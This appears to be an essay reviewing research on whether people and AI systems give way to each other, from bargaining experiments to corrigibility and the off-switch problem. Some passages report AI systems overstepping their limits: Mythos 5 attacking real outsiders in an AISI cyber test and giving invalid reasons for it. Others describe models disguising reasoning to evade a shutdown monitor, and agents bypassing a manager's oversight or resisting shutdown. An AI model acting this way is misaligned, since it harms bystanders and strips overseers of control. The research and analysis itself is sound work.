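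How readily a model gives in to a user is a poor guide to how it treats other parties. GPT-5-mini was the model most easily moved by a user's opinion, but it was also among those that withheld free information from other agents. The two experiments differ in many ways, so this doesn't establish a general pattern, but anyone who chose GPT-5-mini as a considerate teammate because it agreed with them readily could be disappointed.

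### Bargaining with people

No agent in these experiments interacted with a live person. The coding agents and the players in the information game dealt only with other agents, the employees and patients were fictional, and the users who pushed back were scripts or simulations. People may be more patient with an agent than another agent would be, or quicker to spot an excuse.

*TeamBench* (2026) includes 40 sessions in which people worked alone, with agents or with other people on tasks that divided roles between team members. People paired with agents often drifted into quickly approving the agents' work, while all-human teams put more effort into finding out what each member knew. A person who approves everything may end up with a result they didn't want, but this isn't a concession in any useful sense, because they never worked out what they were giving up.

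*Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations with several parties. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) uses a visual display to help people negotiate with an AI over several issues at once.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models bargain much as people do but lean further towards agreement, which makes deals more efficient and less fair. Because this lean costs a company money when a model negotiates its freight rates, the paper's system uses a fixed strategy to calculate every price and concession. The language model, if used, only writes the messages. People chose this concession rule in advance, as they did the weight in a robot's motion planner.

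In the largest recent bargaining experiment, reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people, some labelled as AI, divide points in groups of three. Because people made every decision, the experiment tests how people treat a supposed AI, not whether a real one would make concessions.

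## Do people give way to machines in return?

Even if a machine conceded perfectly, mutual concession would still require people to give way to it. People routinely give way to each other, as when a driver lets a stranger in from a side road. Experiments with money at stake suggest that many stop doing so when the other party is a machine.

### One-shot games for money

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reported nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each person played one game once, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI.

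In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and nothing for her partner. Choosing the equal split is a clear concession, because at two cents a point it costs the second player 60 cents and gives her partner $1.40. In the other three games below, both players choose at the same time.

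| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates (cooperator, other) | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 70 each | 0, 100 | 30 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 each | 0, 100 | 30 each |
| Chicken | 70 each | 20, 100 | 0 each |
| Stag hunt | 100 each | 0, 50 | 50 each |

The AI cooperated about as often as people had when they played the same game with each other.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
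|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In the stag hunt, a player who only wanted to outscore a cooperative AI could have taken 50 points and left it with nothing, but most people cooperated.

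In the stag hunt, someone who expects her partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so she gives nothing up. The same is true of the first player in the Trust game. People in these two roles treated the AI much as they treated a person. They cooperated less with it only when cooperating with a willing partner meant accepting fewer points.

The evidence is strongest for the second player in the Trust game. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken were significant in one-sided tests, which check only for less cooperation with the AI, but would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in two-sided tests. When the researchers repeated Chicken with different descriptions of the AI, people cooperated more than before, perhaps partly because of the pandemic.

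A fifth game, Reciprocity, made the partner's kindness clear, because the partner could gain nothing by letting the game continue. If the partner did let it continue, the participant chose between $1 each and $2 for themselves. Of the roughly 50 people in each group who reached this choice, 43% shared with a human partner and 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

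This behavior varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with the earlier US players. In Japan, 66% of second players in the Trust game chose the equal split with a person and 56% with an AI, a gap that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41% and 42%. People in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

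The researchers had predicted some exploitation of AI in Japan too, and they may have missed a small effect. A survey of 50 studies found that people in Japan view robots less positively than people in Western countries do, which counts against an idea the researchers mention, that animist and Buddhist traditions make people in Japan more accepting of robots. A comparison of two countries can't show which cultural difference matters, if any.

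### Drivers who leave it to the car

Machines can also change how people give way to each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people drive small robotic cars over the internet. Each pair's cars started from opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver could see through a camera on the car. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%. Drivers could earn up to $1.50 in each of ten rounds, with less for a slower arrival and nothing after 30 seconds.

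The payoffs below are for the row player, where b is the reward for driving straight through, c is the cost of swerving, and c\* is the cost when the car swerves by itself.

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0, or b − c\* with automatic steering | b |
| You swerve | b − c | b − c |

Suppose that b is 10 and c is 4. Two drivers who take turns giving way average 8 each per round, while two who always swerve get 6. Automatic steering swerves the car at the last moment. If that reduces each driver's payoff by only 3, two drivers who both go straight get 7 each. Going straight is then better for each driver whatever the other does, although both would still average more by taking turns.

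Cars had automatic steering, automatic braking, both, or neither. Automatic braking stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

| Driving aid | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
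| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with no aid, in 48.6% with automatic braking and in 4.7% with automatic steering. Braking slowed the cars, which gave drivers time to work out what the other would do. But drivers returned the favour only when they could send messages.

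Drivers with automatic steering sped up instead and usually left the swerving to the car. Both cars then swerved together, and both drivers lost time. But neither driver had conceded anything, because each had left the decision to the car. They also had little chance to negotiate. Drivers sent at least one message 42% of the time without any aid but only 15% of the time with automatic steering, often after they had already passed each other.

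Shirado and colleagues describe these drivers as self-centred. By their measure, purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% to 79.3% with automatic steering. But the steering also changed how driving straight affected the other person, so some of this rise may just be people adapting sensibly to a safer road. The cars with both aids are better evidence that cooperation was lost, because those drivers rarely took turns even though doing so would have earned them the most.

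In a further experiment, 15 pairs lost their automatic steering after five rounds but did not give way significantly more in the remaining five. This suggests that the habit of not giving way persists after the technology is removed, though five rounds is a short time to unlearn it.

Even pairs who succeeded in taking turns earned less than drivers with automatic steering. Among pairs who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned 65 cents a round and those with no aid earned 56 cents. Shirado and colleagues call the difference a "surcharge" that people paid for the chance to reciprocate, but the cars were assigned at random, so nobody chose to pay it. People reported being more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of how much they earned, so they seem to have valued the concession for more than the time it saved.

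### What reduces the machine penalty

Researchers call people's tendency to cooperate less with machines the "machine penalty". Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, interpret it to mean that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

A meta-analysis of 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 fits this reading: *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025). In every study, the machine performed as well as the human partner it replaced. People were about 0.65 standard deviations less generous and helpful towards machines than towards people, a fairly large difference, though it comes from only nine studies. They trusted machines about as much as they trusted people, and across 13 studies they played strategic games in much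 the same way with both.

The studies of generosity include dictator games, in which one player divides some money and the other must accept the split. Anything the first player gives away is a concession. In many strategic games, a player also has selfish reasons to cooperate, which may be why the penalty mostly disappears there.

Several recent experiments have looked for ways to remove it:

- **Rewards and punishments.** Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had nearly 2,000 people play repeated games in which they could contribute to a common pool. Letting players reward each other, or punish each other, raised cooperation with supposed machines but left the penalty in place. Letting them do both eliminated it.
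- **Fairness.** In social dilemmas with 1,152 people, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, found that language-model agents overcame the penalty if they acted fairly. Agents that acted selfishly did not, and nor did agents that acted altruistically.
- **Anonymity.** According to *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), when people see only anonymous totals for their group, the group's behaviour predicts how much they cooperate and the label on their partner does not.

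Conversation also seems to help, as it did for S# with its human partners. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. People cooperated with it 49% of the time when they could not talk to it, and 84% when they could chat with it once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI.

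There was no machine penalty when people could chat, but the experiment doesn't show that chatting removed one, because no human pairs played without chat.

It's also unclear how much anyone gave up. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if neither did, while a player who defected when the other cooperated earned 37. After every round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. GPT-5.2 usually opened by cooperating and then copied its partner's last move. Against a partner like that, someone who always defects can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points, and someone who always cooperates 150. A selfish player who understood this would cooperate every time. Chat may therefore have helped people see that cooperating was in their interest, rather than made them more willing to concede.

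People treated human and AI partners differently. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was to copy the partner's last move, while the most common one against the AI was to cooperate whatever happened. Cooperation seldom broke down, so it is hard to be sure that people would have put up with a defecting AI. When it did break down, the person had almost always defected first.

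### If the machine needs nothing from people

In these experiments, people could usually refuse to give way without losing much. If AI became far more capable than people, it might be able to do the same. Mohseni (2026) models this possibility in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni challenges the hope that AI will keep treating people well because it needs them.

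The model has two parties, people and AI, who divide one unit of resources. Its main variables are:

- **x**, the share of the resources that goes to people. The AI gets the rest.
- **s**, how productive resources are in human hands. It was 1 before AI and is higher afterwards.
- **κ**, the AI's capability, meaning how much it produces per unit of resources.
- **θ**, the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people's help.
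- **x̄**, the smallest share that keeps human labour and institutions going. If people get less, the AI loses their help.
- **α**, the AI's alignment, meaning how much weight it gives to people's payoff. At 0 it doesn't care about them at all.
- **p**, the AI's bargaining power.
- **δ** and **γ**, what people and the AI lose if bargaining fails.

In Mohseni's calculations, people's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of the resources. Before AI, they had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. With AI, they reach that payoff again when their share is 1/s, which Mohseni calls x_h.

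The main theorem says that if α is 0, some division leaves both parties better off than they would be without each other if, and only if,

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

An AI that doesn't care about people will never give them more than their help is worth to it. Both sides can gain only while that help is worth more to the AI than the share people need.

Suppose s is 4, so people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before AI. Let x̄ be 0.1 and κ be 10. If θ is 0.5, the AI could produce 5 units without people. If people get 40% of the resources, the AI produces 6 units and people's payoff is 0.80, so both gain. If θ rises to 0.8, the AI could produce 8 units without people, so it would refuse to give them more than 20%. That would leave them with a payoff of 0.55, less than they had before AI. Making the AI a hundred times more capable changes neither result, because it multiplies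 what the AI gets with and without people by the same factor.

People can lose out even while the AI depends on them. Suppose again that θ is 0.5, and that people would lose half of their old payoff if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only the 10% that keeps them working. Their payoff would be 0.33, about half of what they had before AI, and they would accept because refusing would leave them with 0.32.

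In this model, an AI with an α of 0 never concedes anything. It gives people something only in exchange for their help, and stops when it no longer needs that help. If the AI needs no help at all and holds nearly all the bargaining power, people stay above their old level only if α exceeds κ / (κ + s/e). With s at 4, α must exceed 0.87 when capability, κ, is 10, and 0.9985 when it is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the requirement approaches perfect alignment as κ grows.

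The theorem itself is hardly surprising. The pessimistic conclusion comes mostly from assumptions that Mohseni states openly but does not prove:

- **Independence grows with capability.** If new tasks for people keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1.
- **The AI's goals are insatiable.** Near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's. An AI whose goal it could satisfy would need much less.
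- **People lose something when bargaining fails.** If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from them, δ is 0. Mutualism still ends, but people keep what they had.
- **People's ability to impose costs does not keep up.** In the example, people facing a fully independent AI would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. Even then, Mohseni would not call the result mutualism, since the AI would be better off without them.

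Growth would help people more than the worked case suggests. If AI made resources 20 times as productive when people used them, people would need only 5% of them, and mutual gains could last until θ reached 0.95, as long as x̄ was no higher than 5%. Mohseni replies that growth reduces the resources needed to keep people but gives an indifferent AI no reason to keep them. That seems right, provided the AI needs nothing from them.

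In the model, generous AIs that leave people a quarter of their resources grow more slowly than selfish ones that leave them nothing. The selfish variants therefore spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the generous ones give away. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 60% of their resources, the expected penalty is 30%, which is enough. If monitors catch only a third, the expected penalty is 20%, and the selfish variants take over.

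### Do people owe a machine anything?

One response to the games is that people did nothing wrong. A delivery robot has no feelings to hurt, and a person who goes through a door ahead of it saves a few seconds. Karpus and colleagues accept that it may be rational to exploit a machine that can't feel. They also suggest that people concede to each other partly because each sees the other giving something up. If people think a machine only does what someone built it to do, they may see no sacrifice to repay.

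They would often be right. If a robot yields only because of a weight its designer chose, it would be slightly odd to thank it by conceding something in return.

Some philosophers disagree. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* argues that exploiting an artificial companion can wrong the companion itself. But the argument concerns care robots that befriend people without deceiving them, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't obviously apply to a self-driving car or a parcel robot.

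A better reason to give way is that the machine's loss usually falls on somebody else, such as a passenger waiting for an empty car. People don't seem to think much about this. In some of the repeat experiments, the researchers told players that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented, but players in the Trust game still exploited it. An unnamed institution is easy to ignore, though, and Karpus and colleagues call for experiments in which the AI's payoff matters to a particular person.

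One-sided yielding has a practical drawback, whether or not people owe machines anything. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, warns that if nobody lets autonomous cars join the traffic, they will cause jams on the side roads. This would resemble the freezing robot problem, except that people would cause it by choice.

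The Trust game gives a rough idea of what is lost when people exploit an AI. An AI that always trusts the second player gets 70 points if she shares and nothing if she doesn't. At the American sharing rate of 34%, it averages about 24 points, less than the 30 it would get by stopping at once. An AI that learned from these encounters to maximize its score would therefore stop at once. The second players would then get 30 points each instead of an average of about 90, so exploiting the AI would benefit them only until it learned. In Japan, where 56% shared, the AI would average about 39 points and do better to keep trusting people.

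So people can have good reasons to give way to a machine even if they owe it nothing, but some still won't. Jurgis Karpus, the study's first author, asks whether a polite self-driving car should therefore become more aggressive to be useful. The altruistic agents failed to overcome the machine penalty, which favours some firmness. But a player who misjudges a firm opponent in a game loses a dollar or two, while a pedestrian who misjudges a firm car could be killed. Trying signals first would be safer. Two stock phrases made human drivers nearly five times as likely to take turns, and a car could easily display "Go ahead" and "Thank you", though Shirado and colleagues tested them only between people.

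## Should corrigibility include yielding to the people nearby?

A car that slows to let a pedestrian cross is giving way to someone who has no authority over it. AI safety researchers define corrigibility only in relation to the people who do have authority over a system. Under a wider definition, a corrigible system would also give way to anyone nearby.

### What corrigibility requires now

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They list four minimum conditions:

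- It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it modifies itself or builds new systems.

All four conditions are about the programmers. The paper then considers a simpler problem, a system with a shutdown button. The system should shut down when somebody presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and build other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too. Until the button is pressed, it should carry out its normal task. A delivery robot could meet all of these conditions while pushing past every visitor in the hospital, if its normal task rewarded only speed.

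Because corrigibility leaves the task open, designers can aim for it without first specifying everything people value. Nayebi (2026), who restates the shutdown conditions, calls it a more "universally neutral" safety target for this reason.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose a stricter version of corrigibility in which the system's only goal is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. The system accepts shutdown or a new goal unconditionally, explains its reasoning, and asks for advice before doing anything irreversible.

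In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the system checks before fetching coffee that nobody will be upset if the coffee is moved or drunk. It makes such checks to avoid consequences its principal did not expect. In another example, the principal tells the system to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the system gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the system was pursuing something other than its principal's control. In their training material they use a substitute word, "anapartistic", partly because language models associate "corrigibility" with balancing the concerns of several stakeholders.

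The principal can still order the system to be considerate. In one proposed test, the principal tells the system how to treat third parties and later gives it a conflicting instruction, which the system should follow. So the system would be considerate to a visitor in a hospital corridor for as long as the hospital wanted it to be.

Other definitions don't require yielding to bystanders either. Carey and Everitt's formal variant, shutdown instructability, implies that the system avoids harming its user, who is usually a principal. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Anthropic's AI model Claude that lists, as a safe behaviour, avoiding side effects its principals wouldn't approve. Avoiding such side effects protects a bystander only if the principals would object to what happens to her.

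### What the proposal would add

The yielding proposal does not seem to have a standard statement. Chakraborty (2026) comes fairly close in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, arguing that "conditional mutualism under governance" should replace obedience as the model for living with AI. But the theory describes relations between people and AI across whole societies and doesn't settle what a robot should do when it meets a visitor in a doorway.

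A usable version has to settle at least four things. One reasonable way to do it would be:

- **Who the system yields to.** Anyone whose own activity it is about to get in the way of, whether or not that person is a principal.
- **Over what.** The way it carries out its task, such as its route, speed, noise or place in a queue. Bystanders get no say over the task itself, the principal's money and data, or the system's safety settings.
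- **How much.** No more than the other person gains, and never more than a limit that the principal sets for each encounter and for the day.
- **Who can override it.** The principal can suspend yielding at any time, and correction always takes priority over it.

Suppose a hospital allows its robot to lose up to 10 seconds per encounter, and 300 seconds a day, yielding to people. A robot that waits 4 seconds at every doorway uses up its daily allowance after 75 doorways, while one that slows and turns instead loses 1.5 seconds each time and can pass through 200. When the allowance runs out, the robot still has to avoid hitting people, but it no longer has to let them go first.

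The main change is that this robot would yield unless its principal had told it not to, whereas the system that fetches coffee is considerate because it expects its principal to want that. The two would usually behave alike with a considerate principal, but they would differ if the hospital had never thought about visitors.

A stronger version would prevent the principal from turning off the robot's yielding. That would protect visitors from a hospital that didn't care about them, but the robot would have to resist a change its principal wanted to make. Resisting that change would violate the first of Soares and colleagues' conditions.

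None of this requires mutual concession. The visitor doesn't have to give anything up, and a robot that yields according to the hospital's limits is largely following a rule.

### Harm to people with no say

Much of the case for the proposal is about protecting bystanders. A visitor can't retrain the robot, probably doesn't know whom to call about it, and never agreed to share a corridor with it. A safety property that covers only people who can issue corrections leaves out those least able to protect themselves.

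Correction can also come too late. A robot and a person 4 metres apart and closing at 2 metres per second will meet in two seconds. A supervisor watching several robots on a screen could easily need longer than that to notice the problem and press a button. Even a prompt stop may leave the robot standing in the doorway. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction". A stop button on the robot would let the visitor react faster, but it wouldn't move the robot half a metre to the left, which may be all she wants.

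Software agents can harm strangers too. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of its cybersecurity abilities, Claude Mythos 5 acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

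In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation for the institute. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. These problems were especially prominent in this model, but models from other providers showed similar ones. Designers therefore can't assume that a model will spare strangers just because it can tell they are real.

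Such incidents appear to be rare, at least in Anthropic's records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The AISI incident supports the yielding proposal less than it might seem to. The testers had not authorized the attacks, so a model that stayed within its principals' limits would have left the strangers alone. Corrigibility as researchers already understand it would have prevented the attacks if the model had reliably had it. Leaving strangers unharmed is also a much lower standard than yielding to them, and few people would call it a concession.

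### Strangers who steer, and strangers who disagree

An obvious objection is that anybody could steer or block the system. Bored teenagers could stand in front of a delivery robot all afternoon, and people in the experiments described earlier readily exploited machines that gave way.

Limits on yielding help, because a bystander can delay the hospital's robot by at most 10 seconds and can't send it somewhere else. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defines corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through "designated channels", which don't include standing in a corridor. But thirty teenagers who claim 10 seconds each would use up the whole day's allowance in five minutes, and the robot would then stop yielding to a patient on crutches. To prevent this, the robot would have to recognise people who are obstructing it on purpose, which is much harder to specify than a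 time limit.

Software agents are more exposed because a stranger's request may reach them as text, just as an instruction does. Many language models already abandon correct answers under pressure from users, so training them to be more accommodating could make them yield when they shouldn't.

People's demands also conflict. The patient on crutches wants the robot to slow down, while a nurse behind it wants it to hurry. Potham and Harms propose testing their system on disputes between stakeholders and on unclear authority, and a corridor full of strangers would produce many more such disputes. A robot with no policy still favours somebody, probably whoever pushes hardest. The hospital can do better by giving priority to emergencies first and then to people who have difficulty moving.

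That is a decent reply, but it requires somebody to decide whose time matters more, so corrigibility would lose the neutrality that Nayebi values in it.

### How yielding differs from accepting correction

| | Accepting correction | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Principals, through agreed channels | Anyone nearby |
| What changes | The system's goal or settings, or whether it runs at all | How it does the next part of its task |
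| How long it lasts | Until the principals change it again | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Can the system refuse? | No | Yes, once it reaches the limit |

The most important difference between yielding to people nearby and accepting correction is whether the robot may refuse. A robot that always yielded would be useless, so it must sometimes refuse to yield, but it would be dangerous if it sometimes refused correction. If designers train both behaviours as a single trait, the system may learn that it can also refuse correction once it has made enough concessions.

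The problem is worse if the yielding is meant to be mutual. To trade concessions, a system needs an objective of its own, and almost any objective gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Soares and colleagues show why designers can't simply reward it for shutting down. In an invented example, a system's task is worth 10 points if nobody presses the shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. The system can give up 1 point of the task's value to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the system's expected points.

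| Reward for shutting down when told | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the system tries to keep people away from the shutdown button, and if the reward is too high, it tries to get itself switched off, perhaps by misbehaving until someone presses the button. It leaves the button alone only when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on. Designers can arrange that in a simple case, but Soares and colleagues found no method that met all their conditions.

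Hudson has since made progress on this problem by changing how the system's choices are scored. Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it goes straight to its destination and ignores any request to stop, 9 if it first makes a detour to disable such requests, and 5 if it goes straight there but stops when told. Hudson's method scores each route as though the robot had refused every request, then adds a small bonus, say 0.1, if it accepts them. Going straight and accepting requests now scores 10.1, going straight and refusing scores 10, and making the detour and accepting scores 9.1, so the robot goes straight to its destination and stops if told.

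Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance. It also worked in small simulated worlds. A version that changed only the prompt greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

A system could have a stake in its task and still accept shutdown. For example, a robot that wants to deliver parcels quickly could have something to trade and remain corrigible. But the proof does not cover goals that include self-preservation for its own sake, so designers should not give the robot a wish to keep running just so it has something to trade.

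### Intelligent disobedience

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates are already too compliant. A guide dog refuses to step into the road when a car is coming, even if its handler tells it to go, and Mirsky wants machines to have the same ability. In a model that Mirsky developed with Stone, a machine:

1. keeps standing objectives in mind, such as the handler's safety;
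2. works out what the handler wants now;
3. infers how the handler plans to get it;
4. checks whether that plan conflicts with either set of objectives;
5. if so, suggests an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

A guide robot might recognise that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. It can propose another route before they get there.

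One objection to including yielding in corrigibility is that giving way isn't always helpful. Mirsky points out that a nurse may walk up to a delivery robot to collect medicine, and if the robot moves out of her way, she has to chase it. A yielding robot therefore needs to work out what people want before it decides whether to move.

Yielding to people nearby can also conflict with the operator's authority. If a hospital orders its robot through a crowded doorway and the robot waits for the crowd, it is disobeying the hospital. Mirsky would sometimes approve of this, whereas Potham and Harms want a system to obey once it has checked for irreversible damage.

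The two views are easier to reconcile when disobedience means declining to move. The guide dog stays where it is, and its handler can still correct it. But Mirsky also imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. That might save lives, but supervisors can no longer contain a robot that leaves its enclosure whenever it judges the reason good enough. Protecting bystanders from a moving robot mostly requires the robot to refuse to move, as the guide dog does. Letting it override its limits is much harder to justify, especially since Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets weren't real.

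### Promises that a principal can cancel

Some AI safety researchers worry that a corrigible agent cannot keep a binding agreement. Suppose a hospital robot displays "Go ahead" to a visitor at a door, and the hospital then orders the robot through. A corrigible robot obeys, so the visitor can trust the message only as far as she trusts the hospital. This would remove a hoped-for benefit of AI, that transparent machines could make more credible commitments than people can. An agent that enforced a treaty between two countries, for example, could not be corrigible by either of them.

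There are several ways round this:

- The parties can bind the resources instead of the agent, by putting money in escrow with a simple mechanism that releases it on fixed conditions.
- The agent can make commitments that last only a moment, such as completing a purchase once it has started.
- The principal can sign an ordinary contract and have a corrigible agent carry it out.
- A court or other third party can hold the power to override the agent, or everyone who made the agreement can have to consent.

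Requiring everyone's consent is risky if it extends to shutdown, because the other side could then veto switching off a malfunctioning agent. Requiring consent makes more sense for changes to the terms of a deal.

Momentary commitments are usually enough for everyday yielding, since the visitor is through the door before anyone is likely to intervene. Taking turns over weeks is harder, because someone who gives way today on the robot's promise to give way tomorrow is relying on the hospital not to change the robot's settings overnight.

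### When several agents share a supervisor

When a building contains many robots, each one's willingness to accept supervision can depend on what the others do. In the original off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what its human wants does better by waiting for her decision. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) extend this game to several agents and ask whether agents that would wait when alone still wait when others are present.

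In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each can launch its campaign without permission, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. The manager knows each campaign's true value but chooses somewhat erratically. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the combined value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. The table shows the first agent's expected results.

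| First agent's choice | If the second scraps its campaign | If the second launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Ask the manager | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | −0.48 |

If there were no other campaign, the first agent would ask the manager before launching, because the manager might know something it doesn't. But if the second agent launches, asking would let the manager run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money, so the first agent launches too. The second agent reasons the same way, and both bypass the manager, even though they both want the firm to make money and disagree only about how.

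Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, any number of agents that would each wait when alone also wait together. But a small departure from that sum can break the result. With the same uncertainty as in the advertising example, an agent asks only if it expects its action to gain or lose no more than 0.5, so an agent that expects to gain 0.4 asks. If running both campaigns adds a fixed 0.15, the same agent expects to gain 0.55 when it expects the other campaign to run, and it no longer asks.

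People need to give way when their actions interfere with each other. The values of two robots are roughly additive when they are in separate corridors, but not when they are heading for the same doorway, because each slows the other down. The guarantee that both robots will accept supervision may therefore not hold in the situations where yielding is most useful.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports a related result for two robots that can each choose an action or let a human choose for them. Whether both accept supervision depends on what they believe about the situation and how rational they think the human is. When they are unsure whether their interests conflict, a robot sometimes becomes more willing to accept supervision as its estimate of the human's rationality falls. Designers therefore can't rely on intuition to predict when a pair of robots will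 defer.

Both models have a single human supervisor. A hospital's robot and a visitor's robotic wheelchair answer to different people, and Agrawal and colleagues expect such cases to be even harder.

### Consideration as a separate requirement

The alternative is to leave corrigibility as it is and require consideration for bystanders separately. A designer would include other people's delay and discomfort in the system's normal objective, as human-aware motion planners do, and then make sure the system accepts correction whatever its objective. Hudson's method suits this approach because it makes almost any goal corrigible. Hudson also suggests using the original goal to ensure that shutdown itself doesn't cause harm.

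How designers make a robot considerate matters. Soares and colleagues advise against building a system with a harmful incentive and then adding penalties to restrain it, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element. A robot rewarded only for speed but penalized for every complaint has an incentive to make complaining difficult. Rewarding it each time it yields isn't much better, since it could collect more rewards by staying near busy doorways.

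Separate requirements are also easier to test. A robot might step aside for everyone and still resist being switched off, and a single score for "corrigibility" might not show this. Potham and Harms hope that corrigibility, because it is a simple idea, will survive as models become more capable. It would be much less simple if it included a theory of how much a robot owes each person in a corridor.

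One argument for including yielding in corrigibility is that principals might otherwise leave out consideration for the people nearby. But the yielding proposal lets the principal suspend yielding, so an indifferent hospital could switch it off on the first day. Rules that bind the hospital would do more to prevent this. Potham and Harms want principals to be legally accountable for what their systems do, and they want technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Those measures are better suited to serious harm than to a four-second delay. For small conflicts, a city or a building's owner could set traffic rules for robots, much as they do for cars and bicycles.

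The requirements can still conflict when they are kept separate. Suppose a robot is backing out of a doorway for someone in a wheelchair when its supervisor presses stop. Stopping immediately would trap her, but finishing the move would put a bystander ahead of a correction, and a system that can finish one more thing before shutting down has a loophole to exploit. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem. Here, the designers could decide in advance that clearing a doorway is part of shutting down, so that the robot never has to weigh the person in the wheelchair against the order to stop.
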